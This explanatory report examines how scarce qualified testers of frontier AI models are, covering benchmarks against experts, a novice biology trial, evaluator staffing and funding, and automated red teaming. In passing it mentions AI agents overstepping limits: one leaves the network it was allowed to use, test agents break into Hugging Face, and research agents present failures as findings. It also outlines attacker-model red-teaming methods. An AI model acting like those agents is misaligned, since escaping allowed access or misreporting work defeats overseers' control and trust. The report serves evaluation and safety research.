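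Training is most promising for people who test safeguards. They can practice efficiently because they find out almost immediately whether an attack has worked. Domain experts can learn enough to test refusals themselves, as Anthropic's biosecurity experts did in 2023. A laboratory worker could also learn fairly quickly to apply a scoring guide for a familiar procedure.

Deep knowledge of a field takes years to acquire. AISI says its expert-level hacking tasks typically require more than 10 years of human experience. Even during a two-year course, models could improve substantially. If the length of hacking tasks they can complete kept doubling every eight months, it would grow eightfold over the two years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold. Longer tasks don't necessarily require proportionally more knowledge to judge, but a course designed around current models could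 be out of date before anyone finished it.

### Can the model assist its tester?

Ahmad and colleagues expected that automated methods would relieve some of the pressure as they improved, by directing people's time to the most valuable areas. An AI assistant is most useful when it finds something a person can check. For example, it might point to the line in a 20-hour record where an agent left the network it was allowed to use. The tester can read that line herself, although she may not know what the assistant missed. Assistants can also write variations on attacks, so the objection that automation can reduce the need for expert testers is strongest for long records and repeated tests of safeguards.

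Checking the assistant's answer with a second model is less convincing when the tester lacks the knowledge to check it herself. If she doesn't know that benzoic acid sublimes, a second model's confirmation that 110 °C is a safe drying temperature is weak evidence, especially if both models learned from similar texts. AISI used two AI graders to score its biology protocols, but it also had some of them tried in a laboratory.

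A developer can't run a laboratory trial to find out whether its model would help a skilled biologist create something new and dangerous. A trial with novices would measure something different, a suitable expert takes years to train, and a less knowledgeable tester can't safely rely on an AI grader's assessment. These tests are a small part of red teaming, but the bell-curve calculation is most worrying for them.

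## In which fields do models already outperform the experts who test them?

Models outscore experts on several tests of graduate science and laboratory biology. They also solve mathematics problems that would take a researcher hours or days, and finish some software jobs that take a skilled programmer a working day. The evidence is much weaker for work that has no answer key. In a laboratory trial with 153 beginners, those with AI models did not complete significantly more of the work than those with only the internet. Researchers who gave AI agents the questions behind their own unpublished papers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

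### Graduate science

GPQA ("graduate-level Google-proof Q&A") has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The experts who wrote them tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions they later judged flawed, according to a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour on each question on average. Random guessing among the four options would give a score of about 25%.

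OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.

Astra's 96% on Diamond can't be compared directly with the experts' 65%, which is for the full set. A question entered Diamond only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the outsiders did not, so those experts' score on Diamond is necessarily 100%. Other experts would presumably score lower, but the 65% doesn't show how much lower. The selection also removed questions that experts got wrong or disagreed about, which are probably the ones where a tester's judgement would matter most.

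The comparison also doesn't account for the model's breadth. Each expert answered questions in one field, while the model answered questions in all three. A developer would need at least three testers to cover all three fields, even if each knew as much as the model about their own field.

The outsiders' 34% may be the most useful of these figures for red teaming. Clever people with a browser and half an hour did only a little better than chance on four-option questions. A generalist who has to judge a model's free-form answer in an unfamiliar science, without a list of options, is unlikely to do better.

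### Laboratory biology

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models on the text-only part of the test's newest version and on three related tests. Beam is the company's model, which anyone can download.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best of the 13 models |
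|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Median below 31% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Median below 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Mean below 14% | 47.9% |

On the human pathogen test, even the weakest model scored 48.3%, well above the reference score of experts who answered questions matched to their own specialities.

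The experts' score of 21.1% on the virology questions is low largely because the marking is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting exactly the right ones. If someone has an independent probability *q* of judging each statement correctly, their chance of getting all *n* right is *q*^*n*. With seven statements, the experts' 21.1% corresponds to judging about 80% of statements correctly, and the model's 56.4% corresponds to about 92%. The model is still ahead, but the experts know far more virology than their score suggests.

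An expert might also catch some of the model's mistakes. If the two made their errors independently, only the expert would be right on about 9% of the questions, and only the model on about 44%. An expert who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would therefore introduce many more errors than they corrected. In practice, some questions are probably hard for both, so the expert would correct the model on fewer than 9%.

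The questions in World-Class Biology are open-ended, and three AI models grade the answers by majority vote. They use scoring guides written by experts, which list the required content and likely scientific errors. SecureBio ran the human evaluation separately, so differences in grading could account for part of the gap between human and model scores.

None of these tests involves laboratory work. The virology scores also exclude 172 questions that require images, though looking at cells is a large part of a virologist's work. Reflection AI also asked models to plan DNA fragments for ten target sequences, and three models passed the automatic checks on every attempt. The company cautions that passing doesn't establish that a supplier would accept the fragments or that anyone could assemble them.

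### Can beginners use what the models know?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Both groups first had four hours of training in using such models.

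Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modeled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was a harmless kind that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

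The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a moderate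 hindrance to a substantial benefit, and the pooled analysis was not part of the original plan.

The models helped least when participants had to identify particular DNA fragments and reagents. They often gave wrong sequences, which a beginner was unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Hong and colleagues point out that test questions written by experts in technical language hide this difficulty, because the person asking already knows what to ask.

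This result does not necessarily contradict AISI's finding, described earlier, that models greatly improved beginners' odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. AISI's participants had to write a plan, while the participants here had to make one work in the lab. A model could help a great deal with writing a plan but only a little with carrying it out.

The trial's main weakness as evidence about today's models is its age, since it ended in August 2025. Reflection AI has since compared Beam with another recent model in a trial with 20 beginners, but the beginners only wrote plans. They all used a model, so the trial could not measure what either model added to a web search. The company says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Models from 2026 may give beginners practical help, but a virology score of 56% is not enough to show that they give a lot.

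### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. These times describe the problems' difficulty and are not a human score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which means it missed one problem.

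Mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, before adding it to the collection. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random sample and reported errors needing correction in only about one problem in 20. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of these were real, according to the notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026. It had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42% had errors.

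The figures may not count exactly the same kinds of error, but the expert reviewers evidently missed a great deal. The change log for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes a public problem with a wording mistake. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, which differed from the one its author intended. Here the models were more accurate than the test itself and also outperformed the people who might have taken it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so OpenAI's own scores deserve some extra caution.

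The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI turned to unsolved problems because its models had done so well on existing maths tests. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes the manuscripts as covering 372 families of results.

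Solving a problem that mathematicians have tried to solve for decades is a stronger claim than a high test score. But a problem can also be unsolved because few people have tried to solve it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some of the questions in the AI mathematical works OpenAI published were so specific that mathematicians doubted anyone at the company had thought of them and suspected that the model had posed them itself.

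#### Who has checked the manuscripts?

No single body has checked all 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released. The company withdrew three within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, but they include only manuscripts in which somebody found a problem quickly.

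OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work. The group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Other mathematicians found the papers hard to assess. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University compared some of the texts to junk he would have deleted if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

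About two in five of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Sutherland worries mainly about the rest. OpenAI itself had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that, for an earlier set of research problems, "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

#### What does a formal proof settle?

Lean checks that a proof's conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, but a person still has to decide whether the code states the intended theorem. Suppose someone means to prove a result about all triangles but writes a definition that includes only right-angled ones. Lean would correctly accept a proof of Pythagoras's theorem for these "triangles", even though the theorem is false for triangles in general.

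OpenAI's best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion, raised a milder concern. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof mathematicians have been reading is not the one the computer checked.

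Even a short problem statement can be written incorrectly in Lean. Epoch AI built a newer test from 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and used AI to write the formal versions of 18 of them. Epoch warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that mistakes might remain, and asked for expert review.

A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. Lean still saves experts an enormous amount of work, because they can concentrate on a few definitions and the final statement instead of hundreds of steps. Without Lean, reading a proof can be very slow. In 2025, three former winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad could mark an OpenAI model's answers to the contest, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* describes. But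 in October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, with a proof of 1,147 pages. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it.

### Software

METR compares models with programmers by the length of the tasks the models can do. It records or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

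The model is expected to fail half of the tasks that take programmers 12 hours, and those times come from programmers who finished the task. The result therefore does not mean that the model was as good as a programmer over 12 hours of work. The model may still be much faster and cheaper when it succeeds.

Data on human performance are also scarcest for the longest tasks. In the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest relied on estimates. If the real times were half as long as estimated, a model's estimated horizon in that range could be up to twice as long as it should be.

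Witkin raises further objections in *Against the METR graph*. The main set of tasks in METR's earlier suite had about three successful human attempts each, too few to tell whether a task is long or the people who did it were slow. METR found most of the programmers through its staff's professional networks. Around a third of the tasks in the collection that METR drew on had public solutions, which models might have seen in training.

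Witkin also complains that METR paid people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. This objection is weaker because, as he himself describes, METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. On a task that took eight hours on average, someone earning $50 an hour would have gained $50 by taking an extra hour but $400 by being the fastest to succeed.

His most telling point is about the kind of work. METR scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real jobs such as limited resources, changing conditions and mistakes that are hard to undo. No model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Today's models would surely do better, but it is still easier to hand a model a long task with an automatic score than a vague request from a colleague.

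### AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less clearly defined work. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers to write a paper good enough for the conference. People who had worked on the original papers reviewed the results.

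The reviewers gave one of the agents' papers 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other 1, a "strong reject". The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

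The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They tried promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon, and then presented the failures as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent, although neither had a paper that met its own standard.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation, any of which could have made them harsher. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failings. Kirgis and colleagues published the experiment before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so it is good evidence about mid-2026 agents but weaker evidence about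 the newest ones.

### Where does expert judgement still make a difference?

In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. One agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that none could work. A human reviewer called this "a huge leap", and the AI reviewer had made much the same objection. The human experts could tell which flaws were fatal, but the AI reviewer listed those among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

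The experiment does not show whether the AI reviewers could tell good work from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

Experts disagree too. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. But many conference reviewers don't specialize in the exact question a paper addresses, so these figures support choosing experts carefully more than doing without them.

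Experts seem less reliable at predicting what other people can do with a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, subject specialists and experienced forecasters estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the group with models did. The trial was too small to rule out that models double the completion rate, but both groups did much worse than expected. The protocols were harder for beginners than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, while cell culture, which was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, was easier than expected.

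A virologist can therefore correctly judge that a protocol would work but misjudge whether a beginner could carry it out. When developers ask virologists to rate how much a model would help a novice, they are asking for both judgments, and only the first draws mainly on knowledge of virology.

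## How scarce are qualified testers, and what limits their number?

Nobody appears to have counted the people qualified to red team frontier models. A few testing organisations have disclosed how many people they employ, what they pay and how much they have raised. These figures point to a shortage of evaluation researchers, who design tests, run them on AI models and interpret the results. There is much less evidence of a shortage of scientists who could judge a model's answers on biology or chemistry. Many people have the training, but secrecy, conflicts of interest and lack of time probably rule out a large share of them.

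Hiring more evaluation researchers would do little to relieve a shortage of scientists. METR, for example, could double its staff without hiring any virologists. The two jobs require different skills, and a virologist can judge a protocol without knowing how to set up a 20-hour test of an AI agent.

### The evaluation researchers

METR, the best-documented case, had about 25 people in spring 2025, according to its job advert *Operations Lead*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put the number at 30 in April 2026, and Business Insider found about 35 that summer, according to Business Standard. In October, CNBC (2026) reported fewer than 50 full-time staff.

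METR's funding grew much faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a shortage of talent, not money.

The pay METR advertises fits her account. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000 a year. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), posted in March, offered $285,548 to $503,116. The bottom of the range had risen by 81% and the top by 38%, though the two jobs may not be identical. At the top rate, $71 million would pay 141 researchers for a year, before benefits, computing and other costs, so METR could afford more people than it had.

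METR attracts applicants, however. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes "strong interest from candidates" between March and June, when it hired researchers from leading doctoral programmes and gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors. Presumably few applicants meet its standard. METR's *Careers* says the selection process can include take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days. The job board listed the March position as on-site in Berkeley and open to applicants in the United States. METR helps with relocation but still can't hire people who are unable to move to California, so its own requirements cause part of the shortage.

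Vals AI, a for-profit startup, has also disclosed comparable figures. So has the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. AVERI's figures come from The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

| Organisation | Main work | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Testing what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them | Fewer than 50 (October 2026) | About $71 million in commitments over six months |
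| Vals AI | Benchmarks for particular industries | About 30, up from 8 earlier in 2026 | $40 million funding round |
| AVERI | Standards for audits | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised towards a goal of $13 million (January 2026) |

All three together would have fewer than 100 people, and many of those don't test models for dangerous abilities. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, not counting its leadership. The combined total leaves out Apollo Research, which is sending six researchers into OpenAI, as well as SecureBio, Transluce, the British and American government institutes and the developers' own red teams. The field is small, but any estimate of its full size would be a guess.

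METR has put a team of six inside Anthropic. Doing the same at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 people, more than all the technical staff METR lists. The security specialist Jacob Krell argued that six is too few. Teams of 30 would take 180 people, which is still a small number compared with the thousands the developers employ.

Legislation could quickly raise demand for testers. A Massachusetts bill would require each developer to have a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor who teaches some of the necessary skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. Nat Purser of AVERI called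 continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable.

### The scientists

Developers have reported the size of some of their expert groups, such as the 41 outside red teamers for GPT-4 and the five biologists in Anthropic's crop disease exercise. These small groups are not necessarily a sign of scarcity, since a developer that used five biologists may have wanted only five.

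Vacancies that stay open, experts who decline and rising fees would be better evidence of a shortage. METR has reported trouble hiring despite high pay, so the case for a shortage of evaluation researchers is fairly strong. In their accounts of expert exercises, the developers don't say how many scientists they approached or why any refused. The case for a shortage of scientists therefore depends mostly on what testing requires and who could meet those requirements.

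### Why a qualified person may be unable to test

Several ordinary obstacles can together leave few testers from a large pool of experts. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 virologists know enough to judge a particular model. Of these, 70% have no disqualifying tie to a developer, 60% would accept the confidentiality terms, 50% could pass the security vetting and 20% could free enough time while the model is available. If these obstacles are unrelated, only 42 people are left.

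Removing some obstacles would enlarge the pool more than removing others. If twice as many virologists could find the time, the pool would double to 84, while removing every conflict of interest would raise it only to 60. The obstacles might also affect the same people, since a virologist who advises several companies may have both conflicts of interest and little time. If the obstacles overlapped completely, lack of time would be the only effective limit and 200 people would remain.

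#### Secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep findings private, but secrecy is a particular problem for academics, whose careers depend on publishing. A biologist could do excellent work under OpenAI's confidentiality terms and have no publication from it to show a hiring committee.

Secrecy also wastes existing testers' time. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's newsletter essay, accepts that there are good reasons to share such work only with those who need to know, but argues that red teamers are probably working through problems others have already solved. It also mentions export controls, laws that restrict sending sensitive technology or technical information abroad, as a possible bottleneck. These laws may prevent a developer from sharing material freely with a suitable tester in another country.

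#### Conflicts of interest

The people who know most about a frontier model often work for its developer or have recently left. Some rules exclude them, such as the 12-month restriction in California's new law on auditors. Organisations also differ on whether to accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR refuses them, while AVERI has accepted them. Brundage described these donors as people who know the industry's problems and want more accountability.

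The supply of testers also depends on who may pay them. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If any payment from a developer disqualified a tester, most domain experts would have to work unpaid or find another sponsor. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but can refuse payment because philanthropists support it, and individual experts may not have such funding.

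#### Time and pay

Most domain experts already have jobs, and a test before release may last only days, as Apollo's test of GPT-6 Astra did. A laboratory head who isn't free for another month would miss such a test.

When tests are short, testers also have to choose what to leave out. *Red-teaming* describes this choice in cyber security. A team can examine one kind of attack thoroughly and learn nothing about phishing, or try many kinds briefly and understand none well. A second team would remove much of this conflict, so a shortage of testers can make an exercise less thorough without preventing it.

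The two groups compare their pay with different alternatives. An evaluation researcher can often choose between working for a non-profit and working for a developer. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies, but a non-profit has no shares to offer. A scientist who tests models for a few hours a week is more likely to compare the fee with what other consulting work pays, including writing training material for the same AI companies. That work can therefore take up spare time that a biologist might otherwise spend on the companies' red teaming.

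#### Legal exposure

Invited testers have the developer's permission to attack the model, but a researcher who tests the public product may break its terms of service just by trying to get past a refusal. The company could suspend the researcher's account, and fear of a lawsuit may keep some people from testing at all.

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for these researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect the researcher's account from suspension. To keep out people who pretend to be researchers, a developer could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies.

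OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. That was useful, but a company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts. It also can't protect them from criminal prosecution, because it can waive only its own claims. The proposal would help most when testing a model for a harm is legal but breaks the developer's terms.

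#### Distress

Some experts could do the work but shouldn't have to read abuse, threats or plans for violence all day. *Organization Matters* cites research that found emotional strain and burnout among people who reviewed AI systems for bias and other harms, caused partly by the material and partly by managers' failure to recognise their work. That research covered a wider group than red teamers.

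The study included interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Their average age was 26. More than half had less than a year's experience, and none had more than four years. This may be because people leave quickly when the work is unpleasant, or because the job is too new for anyone to have done it for long. The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because the sample was small and recruited through social networks and personal referrals.

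### How the limits differ by field

In biology and chemistry, universities and companies employ many people with relevant doctorates, but it is hard to find someone who has experience with the exact procedure and is free to work in secret at short notice.

In **nuclear security**, the law is the main limit on the number of testers. Most people who understand weapon design learned it in government work. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act makes much of this knowledge secret, even if a private person worked it out. Someone with a security clearance might know that a model's answer is correct but be forbidden to tell the developer, because confirming it would reveal a secret. Higher pay can't solve this, so the developer needs a government agency to run the test, or employees with clearances who may hear the result.

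**Cyber security** testers are easier to recruit in some respects, because people can prove their skill by breaking into a test system, without a doctorate or a clearance. The shortage is probably worst among people with the at least ten years of experience that AISI's expert-level tasks require. Legal risk has also become harder to judge since OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, because an outside group has to consider who would be liable if an agent escaped from one of its own tests.

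In **child protection**, the law restricts what even the best-qualified testers may do. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains that the law limits generating or possessing child sexual abuse material, so red teams may have to test lawful substitutes. They need both lawyers and child safety specialists to decide which substitutes are close enough to be informative. If a test unexpectedly produces illegal material, the company must report it to the relevant authority (in the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children).

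The Coalition, an industry group, has written a standard form for these reports. The form makes clear that the material came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim, so that investigators don't waste time. This makes the work safer for testers, but the forbidden tests would still be illegal even if more specialists were recruited.

**Less-tested languages** have plenty of speakers. Tamil has tens of millions, and Anthropic was able to test in it after partnering with organizations in Singapore. Anthropic acknowledges that most of its red teaming took place in English, but this seems to reflect where it looked for testers more than a lack of available ones. Testing for political manipulation in Tamil also requires knowledge of the region's politics, which makes testers harder to find, but there is little reason to expect an absolute shortage.

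Developers limit the supply of outside testers most directly in AI research, because they hire the people who could do the testing. A researcher who leaves for METR gains independence but gradually loses inside knowledge of how the newest models work.

### Is the real problem people, money, access or standards?

#### Money

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money. That doesn't seem to have been true of METR in late 2026. Other evaluators have also raised large sums. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, compared with $8.5 million from the same donor in April 2025. But AVERI had raised only 58% of its goal in January.

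METR's staff numbers also give the funding explanation some support. METR grew by 20%, from about 25 to 30 people, in the year before April 2026. In the next six months, as the new commitments came in, it may have grown by as much as 60%. These counts are approximate and come from different sources, but they suggest that lack of money had been holding METR back and that hiring became the tighter limit once the money arrived. Because a good evaluator takes years to train, while donors can commit money in weeks, some of the current shortage of people may result from an earlier lack of funding.

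Venkatasubramanian was more concerned about the source of the money. An evaluator who publishes an unfavourable report may lose the next contract, and a larger market could make this worse. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares paid AI auditors to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and could go to a more compliant competitor if an agency withheld the top rating. If AI auditing worked the same way, developers' fees would pay for more auditors without producing more honest tests.

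#### People

A shortage of qualified people best explains METR's trouble hiring. The organisation had money and applicants, raised its pay and still could not hire as many researchers as it wanted. Vals AI grew from 8 to about 30 people within a year, which is evidence against a general shortage of technical staff, but building benchmarks for industry is different work from investigating whether an agent has hidden what it did.

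This explanation is weaker for scientists. No comparable figures show developers offering virologists high fees and failing to recruit them. There may be too few scientists near the top of a field for the tests that require them, but the evidence doesn't show how often developers need them.

#### Access

An evaluator can be short of staff overall and also short of access at a particular company. METR wasn't waiting for work, as qualified evaluators would be if access were the only problem, but it still wanted to do more at OpenAI than the company agreed to.

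Outside evaluators' access depends on the developer's staff as well as on documents and models. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three safety employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputes his characterisation. If he is right, adding evaluators would help less, because each would learn less from the staff.

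Limited access more fully explains the shortage among independent academics. They may have the skill and a university salary but still be able to test only the public product, under terms that forbid the most useful tests.

#### Standards

In December 2023, Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* reported the launch of an association that planned a code of conduct, training courses and eventually a certification scheme. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators were still calling for standards for independent evaluators. According to *Red-teaming*, most red teamers learn by doing.

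Without a shared qualification, each employer has to assess applicants itself, which is one reason METR needs its tests and trials. A certificate could make hiring quicker, but it is hard to certify that someone can use a method properly when experts don't agree that the method works. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

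The standard for who counts as qualified can also change the apparent size of the shortage more than any recruitment drive. Nearly all the 10,000 specialists in the earlier bell-curve example might have the doctorate that Europe's Code of Practice accepts as evidence of expertise, but only 13 or 14 were more than three standard deviations above average. A developer using the stricter standard could honestly report that it had found nobody, and under the Code a failed search can excuse it from appointing an outside evaluator.

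## How much of the experts' work can AI systems, crowds and bounties take over?

AI systems, crowds and bounty hunters can take over much of the attack writing, at least where people already know what a successful attack looks like. AI systems can also judge many answers if the harm is easy to recognise. None of them does much of the work that needs a virologist or a chemist, such as deciding which dangers to test for and judging whether unfamiliar advice would work.

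A chemist who tests a model's advice on purifying benzoic acid decides which abilities or mistakes matter, writes the questions, judges the answers, and helps the developer decide what to do about them. Most substitutes for such an expert do only one or two of these jobs.

| Substitute | Choosing the threat | Writing attempts | Judging answers | Deciding what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red teaming | Varies goals that people supply | Yes, in very large numbers | Yes, where the criteria are clear | Can supply training data for routine fixes |
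| AI critics | No | No | Help a person who can check their objections | No |
| Public competitions | Seldom, since organisers usually set the tasks | Yes | Seldom, since programs, models and referees do it | No |
| Bounties | No, the developer sets the challenge | Yes | No | No |

### Attacker, target and grader

In most automated red teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a grader, which may be another model or a simple program, scores the answer. The attacker can use the score to revise its prompt, or the developer can use thousands of scores to train a better attacker.

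*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which 18,444 of half a million machine-written questions, or 3.7%, drew an offensive reply from a chatbot. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the questions, rewarding it when a grader judged a reply offensive. This raised the share of questions that drew offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to keep asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, which often worked.

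Perez and colleagues also compared the machine's questions with ones that people were paid to write to provoke a chatbot. About 36% of the people's questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the machine's. The machine was therefore more likely to find innocent-looking questions that led to offensive answers, which is a good reason to use both people and machines.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

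Suppose an attacker has three attacks that succeed 30%, 50% and 60% of the time. It succeeds about 47% of the time if it uses them equally often, and 60% if it uses only the best one. An attacker rewarded only for success will therefore learn to repeat its best attack, even though the developer learns almost nothing from the hundredth repetition.

Perez and colleagues reduced this problem by penalizing the attacker for moving too far from how it wrote before this training. In a simple version, let *q* be the probability that the attacker used a particular attack before training, *s* that attack's success rate and *β* the strength of the penalty. The best strategy uses each attack with a probability proportional to *q*e^(*s*/*β*). If the three attacks start out equally likely and *β* is 0.1, the attacker uses its best attack about 71% of the time and succeeds 56% of the time. Raising *β* to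 1 makes its attacks more varied, with the best one used 38% of the time, but lowers its success rate to 48%. The penalty preserves variety the attacker already had but doesn't reward it for finding new attacks.

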